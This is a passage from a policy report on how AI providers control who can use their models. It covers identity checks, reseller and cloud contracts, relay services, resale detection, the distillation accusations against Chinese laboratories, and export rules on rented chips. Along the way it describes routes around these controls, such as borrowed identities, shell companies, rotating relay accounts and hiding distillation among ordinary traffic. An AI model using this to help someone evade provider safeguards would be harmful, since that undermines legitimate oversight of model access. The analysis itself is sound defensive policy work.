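| A 30% shareholder that hasn't yet named its own owners | Offer older models only until it does |
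| A product that lets anonymous users send any prompt they like | Limit access until the company checks and caps its users |
| A company in Shanghai that owns 60% | Refuse under Anthropic's policy; OpenAI might accept and monitor |
| A forged document, or an owner under US sanctions | Refuse, and look for linked accounts |

A nominee for an investor in Shanghai could pass every document check, so the provider would then have to rely on traffic patterns. If the company's own engineers work in Dubai, most of their requests should arrive during Dubai's working day, which starts four hours after Shanghai's. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic already looks at indicators such as the time zone on a user's computer. Request times and time zone settings are weak evidence by themselves, since people work late and travel.

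A provider that refuses a company may not be free to warn other sellers. Egan and Heim suggest that sellers share information about evasion, but note that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from doing so.

### Privacy, exclusion and borrowed identities

Users who submit a passport have to trust Persona, a contractor they didn't choose. Anthropic says it accesses Persona's records only when needed, such as to review an appeal, and never trains models on them. SC Media notes that the July policy also covers a template of the user's facial geometry, and that users had already criticized Persona's data retention. Their concern is reasonable because, unlike a password, facial geometry can't be changed after a data breach.

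Anthropic's age check is less intrusive. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, a contractor called Yoti deletes the images once it has checked the user's age and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. That is enough to establish that someone is an adult, but if no data were kept, nobody could notice that someone had used one passport to open 50 accounts. A good compromise would be for the contractor to keep only what it needs to recognize the same document again.

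Some honest people can't pass the checks. Neither company accepts digital IDs, and OpenAI accepts only documents from countries and territories it supports. A user on OpenAI's forum asked whether a Russian passport disqualifies someone who lives elsewhere (*Organization Verification Policy*). Another user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical card and then found that verification was no longer available to the organization.

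OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company can't make exceptions and its staff can't override a result. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for requesting a staff review. Human review costs money, and a clever impostor may persuade the reviewer to approve him. Still, permanently refusing someone over a screenshot doesn't seem to protect anyone.

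The most serious objection is that barred users can borrow someone else's identity, as they did through the brokers in Indonesia, and Qian describes similar recruitment in Africa and Latin America. Better document checks can't solve this, because both the ID and the face are real. But the provider can limit how much can be bought with each borrowed identity. If a verified individual could spend at most $200 a month, a laboratory wanting $1 million of use a month would need 5,000 people. Under OpenAI's rule, none of them could verify a second account, and anyone who later started a business might already have used up their only verification.

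## Setting duties for cloud platforms and authorized resellers

A provider that sells directly can check customers' identities itself. When it sells through a cloud platform or reseller, that company usually deals with the customer first and may hold the only record of what the customer does, so the provider has to use contracts to make it apply the provider's rules. Customer terms are mostly public, but contracts between providers and intermediaries generally are not. For example, outsiders can read the terms Anthropic sets for customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, but not Amazon's own commitments to Anthropic.

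### What the provider can see on each platform

A Bedrock customer who wants to use Claude enters into two agreements: AWS's customer agreement, which also covers other companies' models, and the model maker's own terms. According to AWS's instructions, the customer accepts the model maker's terms by using the model for the first time. First-time users of Claude also fill in a form with their intended use and a website address, and AWS grants access as soon as they submit it. Nobody has time to check who owns the customer between the form and access, although AWS may already know this from opening the account.

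One form covers every account in an AWS "organization", a group of accounts under one main account. If a reseller kept its customers' accounts in its own organization, it could fill in the form once, and AWS would learn nothing from it about what each customer intended to do.

On September 2, 2026, AWS removed from its terms a sentence about sending customers' content to Anthropic for abuse detection, according to the *Change record* (2026) of ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The June terms, which ConductAtlas also recorded, let AWS share information about a customer's use of a model with the model's provider, but not the content. For example, Anthropic could learn that a customer's use had grown tenfold, but not what the customer had asked. The clause permits AWS to share this information but doesn't require it.

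The same customer could instead choose Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS (2026) lists as the other way to get Fable 5.1. Anthropic processes that service's prompts itself, outside AWS, as ConductAtlas (2026) noted when the terms appeared in May. A customer who wanted to hide its activity from Anthropic would presumably choose Bedrock.

Google's Vertex AI has a contractual arrangement similar to Bedrock's. The customer contracts with Anthropic, while Google hosts the model and collects payment. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for the two models also applied on other companies' platforms, but Anthropic's terms don't specify who would hold the records on Vertex.

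Microsoft sells models in two ways. Microsoft states that customers who use Claude in Foundry, its platform for AI models, agree to Anthropic's terms and that Anthropic processes their data. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that this remains true even when Azure, Microsoft's cloud, hosts the model, and that automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's staff. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models itself and analyzes the prompts for misuse, but customers with a Microsoft account team can apply to modify that monitoring.

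An aggregator such as OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. Qian describes it as charging standard rates under enterprise agreements. Requests go through OpenRouter, so the model's provider would see OpenRouter's account and not the user's, unless its agreement with OpenRouter required OpenRouter to identify the user. If OpenRouter forwarded a request to Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic wouldn't receive the text of the request either.

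In the table, "not public" marks duties that would appear only in a private contract between the provider and the intermediary.

| Channel | Customer contracts with | Who applies regional and ownership rules | Who keeps logs | What the provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic may ask for identity details; AWS's duties not public | AWS, for up to 30 days with Fable models; some customers exempt until the end of 2026 | Usage information if AWS shares it, without prompts or answers |
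| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic and AWS | AWS's duties not public | Anthropic | Prompts and answers |
| Claude on Google Vertex AI | Anthropic and Google | Anthropic may ask for identity details; Google's duties not public | Not stated in Anthropic's terms | No prompts or answers, unless Anthropic uses its right to collect them for certain models |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic and Microsoft | Microsoft's duties not public | Anthropic | Prompts and answers; at least the flagged ones when Azure hosts the model |
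| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft, at least for customers in China | Microsoft | Not public |
| Models through OpenRouter | OpenRouter | Division of duties not public | Depends partly on who hosts the model | OpenRouter's account, and the text if the provider hosts the model |

### Passing the rules down the chain

The first duty to pass down is to refuse the same customers that the provider refuses. Anthropic's Bedrock terms, which AWS publishes, incorporate Anthropic's policy on supported regions by reference, so Anthropic can change the policy without rewriting each contract. The published terms date from August 2025, so this is presumably how the ownership ban of September 2025 came to apply to Bedrock customers. The terms that Anthropic supplies through Carahsoft, which resells technology to the US government, contain the same clause.

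This clause binds the customer, but a company that wants to break the rule will accept it anyway, so the seller also needs a current list of companies to refuse. If a platform, a distributor and a dealer each update their lists once a week, and each waits for the company above it, the dealer could be up to three weeks behind the provider. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba concerned nearly 29 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet. At that rate, about 640,000 a day, a customer could make over 13 million exchanges in three weeks. Sellers could avoid the delay by consulting one list that the provider maintains.

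A list of restricted parties can't include every subsidiary and shell company, so someone also has to check who owns the customer. If the contracts don't specify who does this, the reseller and the platform may each assume the other has. The contracts should also specify how to count indirect stakes, since a reseller that multiplies the stakes across tiers might approve a customer that a platform assessing each tier separately would refuse.

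Bans on onward resale are difficult to word because customers need permission to build products for their own users. Anthropic forbids unapproved resale but allows such products, and a "coding assistant" that passes every prompt unchanged to Claude could count as either. The Bedrock terms of Cohere, a Canadian developer, are clearer. Only the customer's developers may use the model directly, everyone else must go through the customer's application, and two people may not share a login. But a reseller could still comply with the wording by offering an application that does little more than forward prompts.

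The provider also has no contract with someone who buys from a customer's customer. Microsoft's terms for models from Black Forest Labs, another AI developer, address this by requiring customers who build the models into a product to bind their users to protective terms. Black Forest Labs can also enforce Microsoft's terms directly against the customer, but a right to sue is of little use if the offender is anonymous or has no assets.

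### Records, audits and missing evidence

Anthropic's Bedrock terms don't require customers to keep records or let Anthropic audit them. Its private contract with AWS may require both of AWS, but an audit is useful only if the records still exist. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba lasted 45 days. If a platform kept every exchange for 30 days, an auditor arriving on the last day of such a campaign would find two-thirds of it, and one arriving a month later would find nothing. For Claude models older than Fable 5, Bedrock doesn't require any retention. For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that automated checks have flagged, so an auditor couldn't discover what those checks missed.

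A contract could require an intermediary to keep ownership papers, approvals and monthly usage totals for several years but let it delete prompts after 30 days. The retained records would show who approved a customer and how much that customer used, but not whether it was training a competing model.

Large companies have pushed for less retention of their prompts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, announced a system that stores monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers can also manage the encryption keys and choose fully automated review. The article also reports that the controls should be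 equivalent whether customers buy directly or through a cloud platform.

This arrangement suits a hospital that doesn't want outsiders to read its prompts. But if a shell company qualified, it would control the evidence of its own misuse. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting the transitional exemption from retention to eligible customers, and automated review might detect misuse before a customer could delete anything. The arrangement's safety depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic and the platforms decide who is eligible.

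An audit can also miss barred customers by chance. If ten of a reseller's 1,000 customers were barred and an auditor examined 50 at random, the auditor would have about a 60% chance of finding none of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to examine about 260. Starting with the biggest accounts would take less work if the aim were to find distillation, but would probably miss small-scale misuse.

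Confidentiality limits how the auditor can share what it finds. Anthropic's Bedrock terms treat a customer's prompts and the model's answers as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may share only with its own staff, agents and advisers unless the law requires more. Anthropic therefore couldn't send a suspicious prompt to Google to ask whether the same customer was active there, unless customers had agreed in advance to some sharing between sellers.

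### Notice, suspension and liability

Anthropic's Bedrock terms require customers to report a compromised or attacked account, but don't expressly require them to report that one of their own users is in China. Cohere's terms cover that case by requiring a customer to immediately report any breach by a user and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting the user off. A reseller may not report a barred buyer, because doing so means admitting its own mistake and losing the sale. A provider could encourage reports by reducing the penalty for a reseller that comes forward quickly.

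Anthropic may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the regional rules. Ending the contract for a breach normally takes 30 days' notice and gives the customer a chance to fix the breach. On Bedrock, however, AWS controls the accounts. InfoQ (2026) reported that on June 12, after the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Withdrawing a whole model is easier than cutting off particular customers because AWS doesn't have to identify them.

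Suspending one customer is harder if a reseller serves many through the same account. Suppose 300 companies share a reseller's account and one of them turns out to be barred. If the reseller doesn't cooperate, AWS must either cut off the other 299 as well or leave the barred one connected. Resale contracts should therefore require a separate account, or at least a separate identifier, for each customer.

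Suspension may also depend on who controls the machines. EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026) reported on December 1 that customers will be able to run Claude on equipment in their own buildings. The customer supplies the space and electricity, and AWS operates the deployment. Anthropic would rely on AWS to switch off the model.

Anthropic's Bedrock terms limit the liability that is supposed to make an intermediary take all these duties seriously. They generally cap damages at a year's fees, as its direct contracts do. The cap doesn't apply when the customer has to cover another party's claim against Anthropic, including one related to unauthorized resale. But that exception doesn't name violations of the regional policy, and few outsiders would have a claim just because a Chinese company had used Claude.

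Even unlimited liability wouldn't deter a shell company with $5,000 in the bank. If it resold $200,000 of access at a 10% profit, it would earn $20,000, and its owners could abandon it before Anthropic sued. A $50,000 deposit, which the reseller would lose if it sold to a barred customer, would put the owners' money at risk. But it would also exclude some honest small resellers that couldn't afford it.

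### The Azure route and the shell companies

The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that some Chinese companies had obtained Claude through foreign subsidiaries and Azure. According to The Insider, companies registered in Singapore bought access through Azure, and staff in mainland China then used Claude over their employers' internal networks. Free Press Journal's report includes a reply from Anthropic but none from Microsoft.

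Under Microsoft's terms for Claude in Foundry, Anthropic processes the prompts itself, so an inability to see what happens on other companies' platforms may not explain this. More logs might not have helped much, because a request from Shanghai that went through a Singapore office would appear to come from Singapore, and ordinary questions about code wouldn't reveal who owned the company. Finding that out required looking up the Singapore firm's shareholders, and it isn't public whether Microsoft or Anthropic was responsible for doing so.

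Microsoft seems to have applied a location rule. Ford and Hawkins reported in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* (Bloomberg, June 2026) that the company does not sell Anthropic's models in China. That rule did not cover the subsidiaries in Singapore, but Anthropic's ownership ban did.

Customers in China can use OpenAI's models through Azure because Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI lets Microsoft set its own policy on such sales, Ford and Hawkins explain. Azure customers there could still use the models after OpenAI restricted direct access from China in July 2024, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI may not be available in China*. Ford and Hawkins's sources said ByteDance was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, which include more than OpenAI's models.

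Microsoft sells AI models in China only to established companies and uses automated monitoring to detect customers who build competing products. But people familiar with the process told Bloomberg that customers in China receive no extra scrutiny, and that OpenAI had complained privately that Microsoft wasn't doing enough to prevent distillation. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment. If this account is right, OpenAI's refusal to sell directly in China does little to keep its models from large Chinese companies, because Microsoft may accept them as customers.

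The same agreements set a stricter rule for where the models themselves can run. Microsoft doesn't run OpenAI's models in its Chinese data centers, reportedly for fear of theft, and instead serves customers from data centers in places such as Singapore. The two companies can evidently agree on a firm restriction when both want one. Verifying a server's location is also much easier than verifying what a customer does with millions of answers.

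The evidence that resellers use shell companies to get enterprise contracts is weaker. DT Next's October 2026 account relies on a South Korean report, gives no number of such companies and includes no reply from Anthropic or Amazon. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of about 30 tenants in a Beijing office building sold access to Claude, but it attributes this to a single occupant. The method is plausible because a company with genuine registration papers can pass a check that doesn't cover its owners.

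In an earlier review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, Reuters found at least 11 organizations that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon Web Services (AWS), which they reached through Chinese intermediaries. AWS replied that it complied with all applicable US laws. That could well be true, because US law at the time didn't treat access to a cloud service as an export, but the reply doesn't show whether AWS knew who the final users were.

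### Central checks or local ones

A provider could make every decision about customers itself or delegate those decisions to its intermediaries. A reseller in Jakarta can read Indonesian company records and visit the customer's office, so it can probably check a local firm more cheaply than the provider can. But resellers will each apply the same rule slightly differently, and each loses a commission when it refuses a sale.

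Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten resellers have 1,000 customers each. Checking a customer costs a reseller $100 and the provider $400, because the provider works from a distance. Nine of the resellers each stop 90% of barred applicants, the careless tenth stops 40%, and the provider would stop 85%.

| Arrangement | Cost of checking 10,000 customers | Barred applicants who pass if they choose a reseller at random | Barred applicants who pass if they find the careless reseller |
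|---|---|---|---|
| Each reseller decides | $1 million | 15% | 60% |
| Provider decides | $4 million | 15% | 15% |

The provider would pay $3 million more for protection against applicants who shop around. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the model can do and how quickly word of a careless reseller spreads. A cheaper option is for resellers to check everyone and the provider to recheck the 500 largest customers. That would cost $1.2 million and concentrate the extra work on accounts big enough for distillation, but it wouldn't stop a criminal with a small account.

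Lawful customers also lose some privacy under central control. InfoQ quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow Claude through Foundry because of how Anthropic handles the data. Resellers may also object, since a provider that learns their customers' names could approach those customers directly.

An independent checker could reduce both problems. The dealer would collect the ownership papers and send them to the checker, which would give the provider only a pass or fail result and a code for each owner. If the same owner appeared behind another dealer's customer, the provider would recognize the code without seeing either dealer's customer list. The provider would still have to trust the checker, and a nominee with genuine papers could fool the checker as easily as they could fool anyone else.

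The provider has good reason to decide for itself who can use the most dangerous functions, as OpenAI does for its specialized cyber models even when customers buy them through Bedrock. These functions have few customers, so the provider can check each one carefully. Ordinary coding models have far too many users for this, so the provider will probably have to accept some bad decisions by resellers and limit how much each new customer can buy.

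## Detecting unauthorized resale

A customer can pass every identity check, accept the contract and then resell access to the account, so the provider has to detect resale from how the account behaves. Relays make this difficult because they use many accounts at once and replace any that a provider closes. Their buyers also vary widely, from students to, according to Anthropic, some of China's leading AI laboratories.

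### Suppliers, operators and buyers

Qian describes the relay trade as a supply chain in which few participants run more than one or two stages. Suppliers obtain accounts in bulk, along with the phone numbers, payment cards and verified identities that the accounts need. Operators forward buyers' requests, collect payment through Alipay or WeChat and keep enough working accounts in stock. Buyers include individual programmers, companies that use a relay for internal work, developers who build access into their apps, and small resellers who buy wholesale.

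This division of labor makes each participant replaceable. If a provider closes 500 accounts, the operator can buy 500 more, and if an operator quits, its suppliers and customers can move to a competitor. Starting a relay also takes little engineering. *Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 relays, 11 of them built on freely available software for redistributing model access. People with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down before the paper was written.

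The researchers found these relays through academic papers, so academics are probably the best-documented group of buyers. Among papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects whose code called a language model over an API, and 21 of these used a relay. A wider search found 187 papers that used one of the 17 relays. Most of their authors worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access, and were presumably trying to run experiments rather than build a rival to Claude. DT Next also describes scholars and engineers who prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Citing another news report, it puts the number of Chinese resellers in the tens of thousands, but it doesn't explain how anyone counted them.

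### How a relay can charge a tenth of the official price

Qian found that relays usually charged one yuan, about 14 US cents, for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Some charged 10 cents or even 5. A relay charging 10 cents would lose 90 cents on every dollar of usage if it bought Claude at the official price, so it must get its supply for less, deliver something cheaper or earn money in some other way.

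Operators can get cheap supply by misusing promotional credits, reselling other customers' unused allowances, exploiting discounts meant for universities and companies, or sharing a flat-rate subscription among many people. A $5 trial credit resold at a tenth of its value brings in 50 cents, which is less than the dollar or two that brokers reportedly paid Indonesians to open an account. Trial credits can therefore hardly support a relay that has to hire people to pass identity checks. At the same rate, an operator with a $200 monthly subscription would break even once its customers had used $2,000 worth of service, if the subscription's limits allowed that much. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost the operator almost nothing, but Qian says their share of the supply is difficult to verify.

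A relay can also answer with a cheaper model than the customer paid for. Suppose a relay paid $1 for Claude and 5 cents for the same amount of use of a weaker model. If it charged customers 10 cents, it could send only one request in 19 to Claude without losing money. Customers who used it for difficult programming would probably notice, so substitution alone is unlikely to explain the lowest prices at relays that keep such customers for long.

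Finally, the operator can keep the prompts and answers and sell them as training data. If it paid 30 cents for each dollar of use and charged customers 10, the logs would have to bring in more than 20 cents for the operator to profit. Several Chinese developers cited by Qian say that operators make their real profit from the logs, but she considers this unverified. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no stated origin circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but they don't confirm the claim, since anyone with a direct account could have made them.

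### What tests of relays have found

Researchers can check for substitution by sending the same questions to a relay and to the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* did this at three of its 17 relays, although Qian's summary says the paper audited all 17. The researchers used a fingerprinting tool, which compares a model's answers with the typical answers of many known models. Of 24 combinations of relay and model, 11 matched the wrong model. At two relays, for example, the model sold as GPT-5 looked more like a small open model from China. In tests on known models, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, so false alarms would explain about one of the 11 mismatches.

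The study's best-known result is that what the relays sold as Gemini 2.5 had low medical test scores. This is weaker evidence of substitution than it seems, because the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three relays. The relays may have used the right model but changed its settings or instructions. The three scores were also nearly identical, which suggests a common cause, though the researchers couldn't establish one.

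*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 20 services that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, using questions that the official models answer correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong. Seven of the ten services that undercut the official price gave noticeably different results from the official model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few services, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time even if price made no difference. Services added to the sample later had to have an English interface and take credit cards or PayPal, so the results may not apply to relays that serve Chinese customers through Alipay. Some of the 20 services may also be lawful aggregators.

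Wu and colleagues also found that, for identical requests, five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. At one service where the researchers could check their account balance, they were charged for the extra tokens. Because providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, extra tokens can cancel a discount. If a relay charges a tenth of the official price per token, a customer who sends a 2,000-token request would pay less than a third of the official price for the input with 4,200 extra tokens, but more than three times the official price with 60,000.

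A service that passes such a test may fail it later. When Wu and colleagues repeated their comparison after 11 to 18 days, seven of 35 combinations of service and model had gained or lost a flag. Some relays may also switch to a different model for only part of the traffic, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate that share. But comparing answers cannot reveal whether an operator keeps the prompts, because a relay can return the same answer whether it stores the conversation or deletes it. The sale of logs is therefore the hardest explanation for outsiders to check.

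### The distillation accusations of 2026

Relays became a government concern when Anthropic accused competitors of using them for distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and further accusations followed.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | What the accuser reported |
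|---|---|---|---|
| February 23 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| February 23 | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts |
| February 23 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| April 23 | White House | Foreign entities, mainly in China | Campaigns using tens of thousands of accounts |
| June 10 | Anthropic | Operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory | Over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in 45 days |
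| July 22 | White House | Moonshot AI | Distillation of Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3 |

Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched technical data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of the company's senior staff. It caught the MiniMax campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

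Activity per account could differ greatly between campaigns. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. The accounts in the Alibaba case averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators and called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

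The White House memorandum of April 23 made the companies' complaint a government position. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent it to the heads of executive departments as NSTM-4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. He accused foreign entities of using proxy accounts to evade detection and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. But he conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original," as Asia Times quoted him. He promised that the government would share intelligence with US AI companies and explore ways to hold the offenders accountable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

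A memo to officials doesn't by itself prohibit distillation. The day before the memo, a House committee advanced a bill that would go further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that the bill would require the government to assess distillation attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them. In late June, Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) found that existing export controls still did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

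In July, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable for its new K3 model (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)). The administration did not condemn distillation itself, and Kratsios praised "legitimate AI distillation", which developers use to make smaller and more efficient models, as vital to open innovation (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

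### Replies and evidence

None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusation, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. China's embassy called the April memo's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said that the US accusations lacked evidence and that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson did not name those companies or offer evidence for this claim.

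The ministry also pointed out that Chinese models now appear very soon after American ones and sometimes lead the world. The short interval is weak evidence against copying, because successful copying would shorten it too. Chinese models' occasional lead is better evidence, since a laboratory can't surpass a model merely by imitating its answers. But distillation could still have supplied part of a leading model's training.

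Outsiders can verify very little of what either side says. Anthropic has published totals, a description of its methods and an approximation of one suspicious prompt, but not the account records. It says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms in some cases, which would help corroborate its account if those companies published what they saw. Even complete records would show only that someone collected the answers, not that a laboratory trained a model on them. Anthropic also had a stake in the matter, since it argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthened the case for chip export controls.

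Judging by the dates, the accusation about K3 is possible. Fable 5 was on public sale from June 9 to 12 and again from July 1, which gave Moonshot less than three weeks to use it before releasing K3 on July 16. At about 640,000 exchanges a day, the rate Anthropic attributed to the Alibaba campaign, Moonshot could have collected more than 11 million exchanges in 18 days. But it had little time to train on the answers, so Fable probably affected only the last stage of K3's development, unless Moonshot had access before the public did.

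### Laboratories or consumers

Qian objects that the April memo and Anthropic both mistake a mass consumer market for a tool of the laboratories. Her criticism applies more to the memo than to Anthropic's post, which says that the laboratories bought from commercial services. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the traffic came from the laboratories, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they were the service's main customers.

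Large companies have good reason to avoid relays, because an operator that keeps prompts may obtain their source code and plans. Ant reportedly used its own Singapore entity and ByteDance's engineers reportedly used personal subscriptions, which is consistent with this concern. But neither company has explained its choice, and Qian lists enterprises among the relays' customers. A laboratory that distilled a model through a relay would also risk the operator selling the same answers to the laboratory's competitors.

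The disagreement affects what a government can achieve. Sanctions on the four laboratories named in the accusations might end most large-scale distillation if the laboratories cause it directly, but the relays would keep all their other customers. If relay operators sell their logs, a laboratory could train on Claude's answers without sending any requests itself. The requests would come from programmers asking ordinary questions, so a system designed to detect distillation would not flag them.

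### How providers recognize resale

A provider can look for signs that seemingly separate customers are connected. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic reported shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing across accounts. Anthropic also compares IP addresses and other technical traces. None of these signs is conclusive, since a university department may pay for 50 accounts with one card and connect them through one network.

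Unusual volume is another sign of resale. If an individual's subscription is busy 24 hours a day, either several people are using it or software is running unattended, but many honest programmers now run software this way too. Volume is most useful as a sign when operators put as much traffic as they can through each account. It would have been much less useful in the Alibaba case, which involved 26 exchanges per account per day.

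The content of requests can reveal distillation. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In ordinary resale, by contrast, many people send unrelated questions through one account. A detector built for one pattern may therefore miss the other, and a relay that carries both kinds of traffic can hide a laboratory's distillation requests among other users' requests.

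Some networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so each seller sees only part of it. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. An indicator could be a payment card or an internet address that has appeared in earlier fraud. Sellers can share these indicators without revealing customers' prompts, which confidentiality terms, such as those on Bedrock, can prevent companies from exchanging.

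Providers could also buy access from a relay, send it recognizable test requests and see which accounts those requests arrive from. If a relay assigned each request at random to one of 20,000 accounts, 1,000 test requests would expose about 975 of them. This evidence would be much stronger than a statistical pattern, because an account that delivers the provider's test request is almost certainly part of the relay. But the method fails when the relay answers with another company's model, and the operator can replace the exposed accounts.

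### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when resellers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to resellers. A test with 90% sensitivity would flag 4,500 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it would also flag 9,950 of the 995,000 honest accounts. If the provider closed all 14,450 flagged accounts, about 69% of them would belong to customers who had done nothing wrong.

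The result depends on how strict the test is, on whether the provider uses a second one and on how common resellers are.

| Test, applied to 1,000,000 accounts | Resellers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Resellers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| Stricter threshold: 60% sensitivity, 0.1% false positives | 3,000 | 995 | 75% |
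| Two independent tests like the first, both positive | 4,050 | About 100 | 98% |
| The first test, with only 500 resellers | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |

A second test greatly improves the result, but only if it uses a different kind of evidence. If the first test checks for shared payment cards and the second for shared billing addresses, a university department will probably fail both. Combining payment data with the content of requests would work better. On platforms where the provider doesn't receive the prompts, it needs the platform's help to check their content.

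No provider has published these error rates for its own detection, or a reliable estimate of how many of its accounts belong to resellers. The number of accounts a provider closes is hard to interpret because it includes an unknown number of honest customers. Chang reported that Anthropic had stepped up its detection in July, which could mean it catches more resellers, more honest customers or both.

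The provider can match its response to the strength of the evidence. A single flag might justify a lower spending limit or an identity check, although people hired to open accounts can pass such a check. A confirmed link to a relay justifies closing the account and examining every account connected to it. If staff spent 15 minutes on each of the 14,450 flagged accounts, the review would take about 3,600 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year. A large provider can afford that, but operators can replace closed accounts within hours, so staff should start with the accounts that carry the most traffic or are linked to the most other accounts.

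## Controlling rented computing power in third countries

A company that can't buy access to Claude can rent advanced chips in a foreign data center and run its own model there. It could download an open model such as GLM-5.2, or train a new one partly on answers it had collected from Claude. Controls on hosted access can't stop the company from running such a model, because its requests never reach the provider. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could still rent those chips in data centers elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, forecast that its releases would slow if it lost overseas computing power, which suggests that it depends on it.

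BIS's remote access rule of November 2026 is meant to stop large rentals of this kind. The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI, following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.

### When a rental needs a license

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. The section covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers these items needs a BIS license if they know the items are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP "to or for" covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS will review applications case by case.

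The license covers moving the chips or changing their use. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a data center in Warsaw, whose operator plans to rent half of them to a company in Shanghai. The manufacturer needs a license before it ships them. If the operator first serves Polish banks and signs up the Shanghai company a year later, the operator needs the license instead. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, although no chip has moved. WilmerHale notes that this duty applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that American companies' foreign data centers are not exempt.

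The ultimate-parent test covers Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary whether or not Alibaba is on any list. Its wording also seems to cover a German carmaker's subsidiary headquartered in Shanghai, so the test would bar some companies that Beijing doesn't own.

The one exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online store or videos in an app, which BIS doesn't consider a comparable threat. Holland & Knight quotes the condition that such a system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting. An operator may find this hard to verify, since chips used to rank videos could also train a language model. The supplier also has to file a report with BIS.

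### Counting to 12,000,000

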